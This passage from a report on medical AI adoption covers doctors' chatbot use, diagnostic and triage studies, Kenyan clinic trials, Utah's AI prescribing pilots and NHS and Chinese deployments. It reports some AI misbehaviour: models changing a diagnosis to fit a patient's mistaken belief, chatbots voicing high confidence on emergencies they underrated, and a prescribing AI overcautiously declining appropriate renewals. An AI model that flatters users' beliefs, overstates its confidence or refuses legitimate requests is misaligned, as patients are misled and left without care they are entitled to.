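The tasks overlap, though. A doctor who asks a chatbot which antibiotic is safe for a pregnant patient would probably call that a summary of the standards of care, but the doctor chooses the treatment based on the answer. The 17% may understate how often AI affects what happens to a patient. The figure also includes the use of some tools that aren't chatbots, such as software that reads scans.

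OpenEvidence, a free AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions using medical literature, probably accounts for much of the growth in research summaries. The company estimates that 40% of American doctors use it daily, according to the American Medical Association, whose journals supply articles to it. Beger, in *The Adoption Problem Is Solved*, says it reached 65% of American doctors by April 2026 and was used in 27 million clinical encounters in a month. That would be about two per doctor each working day. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which makes medical equipment, and isn't a primary source for these numbers.

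OpenEvidence's claim that 40% of doctors use it daily is hard to reconcile with the AMA's survey from early 2026, in which 39% of doctors used *any* AI to summarise research. If the claim were true, practically everyone in that 39% would have to be using OpenEvidence every day. The company may define a daily user loosely, or doctors may not think of looking something up as AI that they "incorporate" into their practice, which is the AMA's wording.

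Beger's description of how OpenEvidence spread is more reliable than the totals. Doctors need only the identification number that every American clinician has to use OpenEvidence.

British doctors also seem to have found chatbots on their own. In a 2023–24 survey supported by the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, just over a quarter of respondents had used some form of AI in the previous year. Researchers then interviewed 17 doctors for the GMC's *Understanding doctors' experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*. Those who used generative AI had generally sought it out and taught themselves to use it, whereas employers had often introduced the diagnostic systems. The AI Futures Project draws the same contrast, though 17 interviews can't show how common it is.

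Doctors still care about evidence. In the AMA's survey, 88% said that validation of an AI tool's safety and efficacy was important to their adopting it. Patients' privacy concerned 71% of them when a tool didn't come from their institution, compared with 42% when it did. Doctors seem to have found chatbots useful enough to start using them despite these concerns.

### A model that outscored doctors on its own

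The best evidence that LLMs can reason about patients comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). The paper reports six experiments with o1-preview and its successor, o1, and compares the results with those of hundreds of doctors.

The most realistic experiment used the 76 emergency cases mentioned earlier, from a hospital in Boston. The model's lead over the two doctors was largest when patients had just arrived and their records held the least information. At that point o1 scored 67%, and the doctors scored 55% and 50%. By the time patients were admitted, o1 scored 82% and the doctors 79% and 70%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

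Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works for making diagnoses in the real world." The records were real and untidy, and the experts who graded the answers could rarely tell which were the model's. But nobody treated a patient on the model's advice. The model also relied on notes from staff who had examined the patients, and the two doctors it was compared with worked only from text, without seeing the patients.

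Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency doctors mostly need to decide who is in danger, what to do immediately and who can go home, and that naming the disease is often less urgent. The researchers now describe their results more cautiously. Their preprint was called *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024), and the published version dropped "superhuman" from the title.

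Two of the other experiments are more relevant to how doctors use chatbots. In earlier studies, doctors worked through written cases with either GPT-4 or their usual resources. Brodeur and colleagues compared those doctors' median scores with the median scores of the models working alone.

| Who answered | Diagnosis (6 cases) | Treatment decisions (5 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |
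| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| Doctors with usual resources | 74% | 34% |

On diagnosis, doctors using GPT-4 scored only two points higher than doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors using it. On treatment decisions, GPT-4 was hardly better than the doctors, so they had less to gain from it. The exact differences are uncertain because there were only five or six cases, and even o1-preview's large lead on diagnosis over doctors without AI fell just short of statistical significance.

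Other researchers have found the same pattern with scans. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which radiologists with AI read chest X-rays no better than radiologists without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone. So doctors can have access to very good advice and still benefit little from it.

One exception is a single-centre randomised trial, cited by Topol, in which eye specialists with an LLM scored 92.2% on diagnosis, compared with 75.4% for those without one. That is a large effect, but a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee that the patient's health will improve.

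### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has gone further than most in testing an LLM on real patients. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year of supervised practice but often has no senior doctor to ask for advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how long it took to make the software useful. Penda started with automatic reminders based on fixed rules. These helped raise compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%, but they covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 it added an LLM that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

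In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with AI Consult, a system that runs in the background. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks each section of the patient's record when the clinician finishes it. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow one means there is advice the clinician can choose to read. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician makes the decision in every case.

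The timing was hard to get right. In an early design, the model checked the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it. Another version set off repeated red alerts, because acknowledging one alert triggered another check. Penda also valued a quick answer over the strongest reasoning, since advice that arrives after the decision is useless.

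Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 of the clinics. Independent doctors judged the notes and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool. As clinicians learned from it, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

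When Penda called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Some of the fall in errors may also reflect better record-keeping rather than better care, because the doctors judged written notes and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones.

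### The randomised follow-up

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda's clinics, run by a second team. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

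Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with AI (the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment mattered because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with AI and 24 saw one without.

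The trial therefore found no significant benefit but didn't rule one out. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. At Penda, which has over 1,000 visits a day, five fewer per 1,000 would be about 1,800 fewer failures a year. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

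Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within two weeks whatever care they receive. The failure rate was 2%, so even a perfect assistant could have helped only one patient in 50 by this measure, and Penda's standards were already high. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes the kind of case that could matter a great deal without affecting the trial's result. A clinical officer, Njeri, heard a sign of a possible heart defect in an infant. Njeri credits AI Consult with the catch, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

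The trial did find better notes. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that, with AI, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. But clinicians did not become noticeably better at prescribing antibiotics correctly or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition, which makes it harder to treat the better notes as proof of better care.

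One likely reason for the small effect is that clinicians often didn't follow the model's advice. The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the model's responses at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's choice about whether to follow it was justified in 28% of cases. A more capable model would not have helped much when clinicians were not following its advice.

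Cost wasn't an obstacle. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Even a small health benefit would justify that cost, though these figures leave out the cost of building and running the system.

### How many patients ask a chatbot

Estimates of the share of people who used a chatbot for health information in the past year range from 32% to 73%, according to Topol. Doctors often don't know when their patients do this. In the AMA's survey, 30% of doctors thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8% said most of their patients told them so.

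The most widely quoted number of users is 40 million a day. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) attributes this number to OpenAI and applies it to ChatGPT Health, a service launched by OpenAI in January 2026 that can also read a user's test results and fitness-tracker data. But *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that only a small group of early users had access at first, so the 40 million are more likely to be people who ask the ordinary ChatGPT about their health.

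### From 95% to 34%

Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots help such people. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out, such as a student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to say which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they normally would, which was mostly an internet search.

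When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for those with one. The two groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next, and both were wrong more than half the time.

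The transcripts show that accuracy was lost at two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, a loss of roughly 26 percentage points. At least another 30 points were lost because participants didn't use correct suggestions the models had given them.

The first loss happens largely because people leave things out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more later in just seven of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what patients say and the tidy case descriptions on which developers test models. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the right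 diagnosis in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and questioning the patient. A written test case includes the results of that questioning, so a high score doesn't show that a model can do the questioning itself.

Models also make mistakes in conversation that they wouldn't make on a test. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In simulated consultations in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models changed their diagnosis to fit a patient's mistaken belief, even when the patient blamed an unrelated organ. This could be a serious problem because real patients often arrive with a theory, although the patients in that study used more medical language than most people would.

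The second loss arose because people without medical training could barely tell the models' correct suggestions from the incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Of the conditions people then listed, 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen among the suggestions at random. A doctor can dismiss a bad suggestion, but the people who most need a chatbot's advice often lack the knowledge to judge it.

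The chatbot's stated confidence may not help them either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence. More than 95% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 psychiatric emergencies that a chatbot judged less urgent than they were.

Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment weren't actually ill, and someone with a terrible headache might describe it more carefully and press harder for an answer. The comparison with internet search is still fair, because the participants who used search were acting too. The researchers also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the results. Scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with a model, and simulated patients did better than real people. These findings strongly support Narayanan and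 Kapoor's claim that developers need to test AI with its actual users.

### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai published the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health. They wrote 60 scenarios and varied details such as the patient's race, access to care and whether a friend played down the symptoms, producing 960 responses. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it underrated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies overall. It also overrated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Alerts pointing users to a suicide crisis line appeared less reliably when someone described a specific plan than in lower-risk scenarios.

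Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that the 51.6% figure for emergencies comes from only four of the 60 scenarios. These cover two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up dangerously in the blood. Each scenario had 16 variations, giving 64 responses, of which 33 were not urgent enough. In the basic version of each scenario, ChatGPT Health sent three of the four patients to the emergency department. The added details, such as a friend saying not to worry, may have changed its recommendations. That would be a weakness, since real patients hear such reassurance too.

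The test's format also affected the results. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. In one of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' own asthma cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care four times when choosing a letter and all 25 times in its own words. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

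On the four original emergency scenarios, however, six models did worse when they answered in their own words. Their advice was graded as not urgent enough in 50% of responses, compared with 17% when they had to choose a letter. This doesn't support the conclusion that chatbots are safe and the test was unfair. All of the free-text answers that fell short advised seeing someone the same day. The scale had no option between "emergency department now" and "within 24–48 hours", so the graders had to count this advice as the latter. Waiting until later in the day could still be dangerous for a patient with ketoacidosis.

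The share of real emergencies that a chatbot would miss is therefore unknown. Many of the answers also depended on something the patient should check first, and a single-message test can't show what would happen after the patient replied.

### Would newer models do better?

Most of these studies used models that were already old when the results appeared. The Kenyan trial and one arm of Bean and colleagues' experiment used GPT-4o, and the *Science* paper used o1, which could only read text. Topol points out that this lets enthusiasts blame any poor result on an outdated model. He says they should prove the newer models are better, and publish quickly.

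Newer models can be much better on written cases. On treatment decisions, o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 (see the table above). The improvement on triage is less clear. In the original letter format, six models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave an acceptable answer in 81.8% of the 60 Mount Sinai scenarios, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health. Some of the remaining errors may be in the answer key, since a doctor who reviewed 15 difficult responses agreed with the key's range in only six cases.

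A better model could plausibly fix part of what went wrong in Bean and colleagues' experiment by asking about missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities. In a small study that Topol describes, 100 patients used a conversational AI, and its diagnoses and plans were about as good as those of primary care doctors. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of patients who did without the AI. Repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with current models would be inexpensive and would answer much of the question of whether better models help.

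### What chatbots add to each side's case

Chatbots are the medical example that best supports the AI Futures Project's account of adoption, even without the inflated 76% figure. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about intensity of use is also weaker now. If nearly half of American doctors use AI every day, it is no longer true that they mostly try it and then stop, although many use it for paperwork and looking things up.

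The evidence on benefit fits Narayanan and Kapoor better. People using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone, and exam scores did not predict this. Korom and colleagues, some of whom work for OpenAI, come close to the normal technology view when they say that the main bottleneck in health AI is now putting models to use rather than improving them.

However, the obstacles here lie mostly in how people and chatbots work together, which developers can improve, rather than in payment rules, licensing or procurement. Penda had to redesign its software and persuade its staff, much as factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, but it went from a button that clinicians often ignored to AI Consult in 11 months. Penda is one determined chain of clinics and may not be typical, but its experience suggests that adapting to a chatbot can take much less time than adapting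 to a new power source.

The Kenyan trial is weak evidence for either forecast. Its results make a dramatic short-term benefit from GPT-4o in ordinary primary care unlikely, but few of its patients had much room to improve. Chatbots may help more where people have no clinician or where a difficult diagnosis takes years, but neither Kenyan study was designed to measure that.

Lawsuits could also slow doctors' use of chatbots later on. Beger describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which a radiologist had missed a lung cancer that AI had caught, and nearly four out of five simulated jurors sided with the patient. The experiment concerned software that the FDA had cleared and a hospital had bought. If courts take a similar view of chatbots, patients could sue doctors for ignoring a good answer as well as for following a bad one. Some doctors would then consult chatbots more often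 to protect themselves, and others might prefer not to have an answer on record.

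## Utah, England and China: what happens when governments act on the barriers

Governments can change some of the barriers that slow medical AI, such as laws on who may prescribe and budgets for new software. In their November 2026 essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge people to work on such barriers instead of treating them as fixed. Recent attempts in Utah, England and China, and an older nationwide attempt in the United States, give some idea of how much time a determined government can save.

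### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

American law lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company's product for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry also has to sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The office signed an agreement with the start-up Doctronic in October 2025 and announced it in January 2026, according to Open Minds' *Draft Agreement Between The Utah Office Of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Doctronic's chatbot renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medication and birth control. It confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medical history and looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database. Then it either sends the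 renewal to a local pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). It can't prescribe controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

The agreement also sets out in advance who is responsible for what. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah shows how states should regulate AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that without such an agreement, a pharmacist who relied on an AI-generated renewal could be breaking the rules, because most pharmacy laws assume that a physician approves each renewal.

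Utah quickly removed the legal barrier to AI prescription renewals, but it still required doctors to check the AI's work. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor has to approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* puts this requirement at 250 renewals in each class of drug. In the second phase, doctors check renewals soon after the AI issues them, and in the third they check random samples. Seven months into a 12-month agreement, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

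### The first results

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases, but this is a lenient measure because one doctor's approval was enough.

The AI declined to renew the other 28%. Doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31% of these, or almost 9% of all requests. That is a safer mistake than renewing the wrong drug, but it reduces how much work the software can save.

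Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the best score any reviewer could get. Deseret News (2026) reported that Doctronic had earlier advertised that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, but that was a different measure.

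It is too early to say whether patients benefit. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Patients may already find it convenient to renew a prescription at midnight or in another language. But the pilot can't save doctors much time while a doctor still has to approve everything.

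Doctors also objected to how Utah had introduced the pilot. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. Officials argued in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. That is a good answer for the first phase but won't work for the later ones. The state has since formed a working group with the board and removed one drug from the list.

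### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI from Nolla Health issue *new* prescriptions. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and Nolla refers severe cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They get a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription 10 to 15 minutes later. Prices start at $4.99 a month.

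ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives Nolla's three stages, which resemble Doctronic's.

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the patient gets the drug | A doctor approves every renewal | Two doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | A doctor checks renewals soon after issue | A doctor checks every case at least weekly, up to the 500th patient |
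| Sampling | Doctors check random samples | A doctor checks 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every side effect or escalation |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Doctronic's 91% agreement would have fallen short, although the tasks differ. The safety target is easier to meet. If none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. That safety test is probably good enough for acne cream, which rarely does serious harm, but it would be weak for a blood thinner.

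The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so Nolla can't reach the sampling stage before the end of December 2026. Its agreement runs for 12 months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. The manufacturer of the retina software IDx-DR accepted a similar responsibility.

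Other companies want the same treatment. By October four had pilots, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on. Utah has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

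Utah therefore took only months to relax a restriction that American medicine has relied on for over a century. It still chose to check whether the software is safe, and it hasn't found a quick way to do that. The pilots also cover some of the easiest prescribing decisions in medicine. If each harder condition needs its own trial, AI prescribing could still take many years to spread, though the state could run many of those trials at once.

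### What the FDA stopped asking for

A state can't waive federal law. The FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's chatbot does. Doctronic's executives consider the chatbot part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

The FDA has loosened its own rules for software that advises health professionals. Under the 21st Century Cures Act, which also exempts most ambient scribes, such software isn't a medical device if it meets certain conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to check the basis for its recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption as covering software that offers a list of options, but not software that gives only one. It revised the guidance in January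 2026 and no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The change is sensible, since a doctor gains nothing from a list padded with worse options. But it mostly helps tools like the chatbots that doctors consult, which were already spreading very quickly. It did little for the kinds of medical AI that had been delayed longest, because software that reads scans still needs authorisation and the exemption doesn't cover advice to patients.

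Removing a barrier also removes an occasion to ask for evidence. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without an FDA review, and an earlier check might have caught its data leakage.

### England pays for chest-scan software

England's National Health Service (NHS) had a different problem, because the software it wanted was already legal. In July 2023 it launched a £21 million fund to help 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run its general hospitals, use AI on chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts would choose the software jointly through 12 regional imaging networks. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed ten of the networks and studied three closely.

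| Step | Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sign contracts | November 2023 | The three networks signed in March, May and September 2024 |
| Start using the AI on patients | December 2023 | The first sites started in May 2024 |

The contracts were four to ten months late. In November 2024, almost a year after the planned start, 42 of the 66 trusts were still not using the software. By June 2025, 23 were still not using it.

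Money didn't help much with the causes of the delay. Imaging networks received between four and nine bids each, and some of the people choosing between them doubted they knew enough about AI to do so. Only two of the sixteen companies that bid won anything. Losing companies disputed the decisions, and some brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their hospitals, so some appointed one trust to handle the contract and others left each trust to sign its own.

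Installation brought similar problems. Trusts stored their scans in different systems, so staff often had to connect the same software separately at each one. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection procedures, and many accepted only forms that followed their own template. Some of the committees that approved the forms rarely met. Where there was no project manager, hospital staff had to do all this on top of their usual work.

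This looks a lot like the series of meetings that the AI Futures Project describes. Ramsay and colleagues found that the obstacles were much like those facing other new technologies in healthcare, but many were avoidable. One network had already standardised its computer systems, so it didn't have to repeat the work at every trust. Elsewhere, a safety officer sped up the approval by joining an extended project meeting to go through the paperwork. A government could pay for more project managers and require trusts to accept a common form.

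Some of the work also shouldn't need repeating. One network used the programme to move its trusts onto a shared image archive, which delayed the AI but should make the next product easier to install.

### A faster report and the same wait for a diagnosis

One of the software's main uses is to move suspicious scans up the queue. The LungIMPACT trial tested this on 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts. AI cut the median time to a radiologist's report from 47 hours to 34. But patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for the diagnosis with AI and 46 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The cancers were also at a similar stage with and without AI, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays*.

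The 13 hours saved were a small part of a wait of more than six weeks. After the report, someone still had to tell the patient, book a CT scan, find a clinic appointment and convene a meeting of specialists. The NHS standard is that a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, but only 477 scans in the whole trial happened that quickly.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that hospitals shouldn't use AI to reorder the queue for X-rays that family doctors request. It favors redesigning the process so that a suspicious X-ray automatically triggers a CT booking before the patient leaves the department. The factories adopting electricity in Narayanan and Kapoor's example needed the same kind of redesign.

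The trial doesn't rule out that AI could help by catching abnormalities that radiologists miss. In 53 cancer cases, the AI flagged the X-ray but the radiologist's report didn't identify an abnormality, and those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis. Staff in the NHS programme are allowed to look at the AI's reading only after finishing their own, so it could help them notice something they had missed but can't save them much reading time.

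In June 2026, less than three months after the trial came out, the government promised another £20 million to bring chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029, according to Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026). Government Transformation's *Government invests in NHS AI to accelerate cancer diagnoses* reports that the hardest scans used to take up to eight days to analyse, and that with the software the average is four. This compares a maximum with an average, so the real saving could be much smaller. Saving time at this step also made little difference to patients in LungIMPACT. The new money may well get the software into the remaining hospitals, but it is unlikely to shorten the wait for a diagnosis unless the NHS also speeds up what happens after the report.

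### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Chinese hospitals installed AI much faster, in about the time an English imaging network might spend choosing between bids. The company DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025 and let anyone download it, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patients' data elsewhere. By March, at least 300 hospitals had started using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis and decision support, according to Zeng, Qin and colleagues in *DeepSeek's "Low-Cost" Adoption Across China's Hospital Systems* (2025), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA.

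The comparison isn't quite fair to England, because the NHS was buying regulated devices that had to work with each hospital's scans, whereas DeepSeek's model was free and could answer questions as soon as someone had set it up. China has roughly 38,000 hospitals, so 300 was less than 1% of them.

The 300 figure is the number of hospitals, not of doctors or decisions. A hospital could announce that it had DeepSeek when only a few departments were trying it, and its leaders had reason to do so while the company was a source of national pride. Zeng and colleagues thought the hospitals were moving too fast. They worried that the models produce plausible but false statements, that doctors would come to trust the models too much, and that many hospitals lacked the security to run them safely. The figure is good evidence of fast deployment, but not of how much doctors used the models or whether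 patients were better off.

China's government has encouraged the spread of medical AI. In November 2025 the National Health Commission and other agencies set a goal for nearly all primary care institutions to use AI assistance by 2030. But the government has kept the barrier that Utah relaxed. Its 2022 rules for online medical care forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025, as hospitals were rushing to install DeepSeek.

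### Looking for pancreatic cancer on other people's scans

PANDA, a program from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, looks for pancreatic cancer on CT scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. These scans often don't use the injected dye that makes tumours easier to see, so radiologists can easily miss small ones. Cao, Xia and colleagues tested PANDA on 20,530 consecutive patients in *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (2023). PANDA found 92.9% of pancreatic lesions and correctly cleared 99.9% of patients without one.

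A hospital in Ningbo, in eastern China, began using PANDA in November 2024 as part of a clinical trial. The New York Times reported in January 2026 that the program had analysed more than 180,000 scans and helped find about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them at an early stage. One patient, a retired bricklayer, had come in for a routine diabetes check-up, and the head of the pancreatic department called him back three days later.

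That is roughly one cancer for every 7,500 scans, which is a low yield. But the patients had already had the scans, so the screening mainly adds the software and the time doctors spend on flagged cases. Pancreatic cancer usually kills because doctors find it too late to operate, so finding 14 cases early is encouraging. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of the two dozen cancers doctors would have found anyway, or how much longer the patients will live as a result of the screening.

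PANDA also avoids some of the delays England ran into. Patients don't need to book anything, and in Ningbo a specialist was ready to follow up on the alerts. A hospital without such a specialist could get much less from the same program. Payment may be a problem too, because China's health insurance agency decided in late 2024 that hospitals may use AI to help interpret a scan but may not charge extra for it.

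### The American subsidy for electronic records

The United States has already spent heavily to speed up the adoption of electronic health records. In 2008, only about 9% of its general hospitals had a basic system. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors payments for using electronic records in approved ways, and later cut Medicare payments to those that didn't. The programme paid out more than $30 billion. By 2015, 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system, according to the federal office that coordinates health information technology.

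*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains In Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) estimated how much of this the subsidy caused by comparing eligible hospitals with those that couldn't get the payments, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The yearly increase in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. The subsidy therefore seems to have added about eight points a year, a large effect for a government programme and strong evidence that money can speed up adoption in hospitals.

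The benefits were slower to arrive. In 2005 researchers at RAND, a policy institute, estimated that electronic records could eventually save more than $81 billion a year. In 2013 two RAND researchers, Kellermann and Jones, found the results disappointing. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and couldn't exchange data, and hospitals that hadn't changed how they worked. The subsidy dealt directly only with slow adoption.

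In *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality After Systems Have Time To Mature* (2018), Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein studied American hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and found that some benefit appeared over time. At first, hospitals whose electronic record systems had more functions had slightly higher death rates, but death rates fell as those functions matured. The study wasn't randomized, so better management may explain part of the improvement. Still, the pattern is consistent with staff needing several years to learn to use the new systems well.

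The subsidy also made it easier to spread later software that depends on electronic records, such as Epic's sepsis model and ambient scribes. Electronic records created some of the typing that doctors hope the scribes will take over.

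## What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Utah relaxed a law and England supplied money, yet neither got AI into wide use quickly. Scribes and chatbots spread much faster without a government programme. Comparing six kinds of medical AI (sepsis alerts, radiology software, mammography, colonoscopy, scribes and chatbots) can show which obstacles mattered most. Six cases are too few to prove a cause, but enough to rule out some simple explanations.

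### The six cases side by side

The first table gives the conditions under which each kind of AI spread. It covers the United States, except for the mammography row, which is mostly European. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so the liability column shows who is most exposed to a lawsuit.

| Case | Who decides | Who pays and who gains | Device regulation | Most exposed to a lawsuit | Change to daily work |
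|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Hospital | Hospital pays; patients gain if treatment starts sooner | No FDA review of Epic's first model | Doctor | More alerts to check |
| Radiology software | Hospital or practice | Hospital pays; insurers often don't | Authorisation needed | Radiologist who signs the report | A separate result to check for each finding |
| Mammography | Screening programme | Programme pays and saves reading time | Authorisation needed | Radiologist | One reader instead of two for most images |
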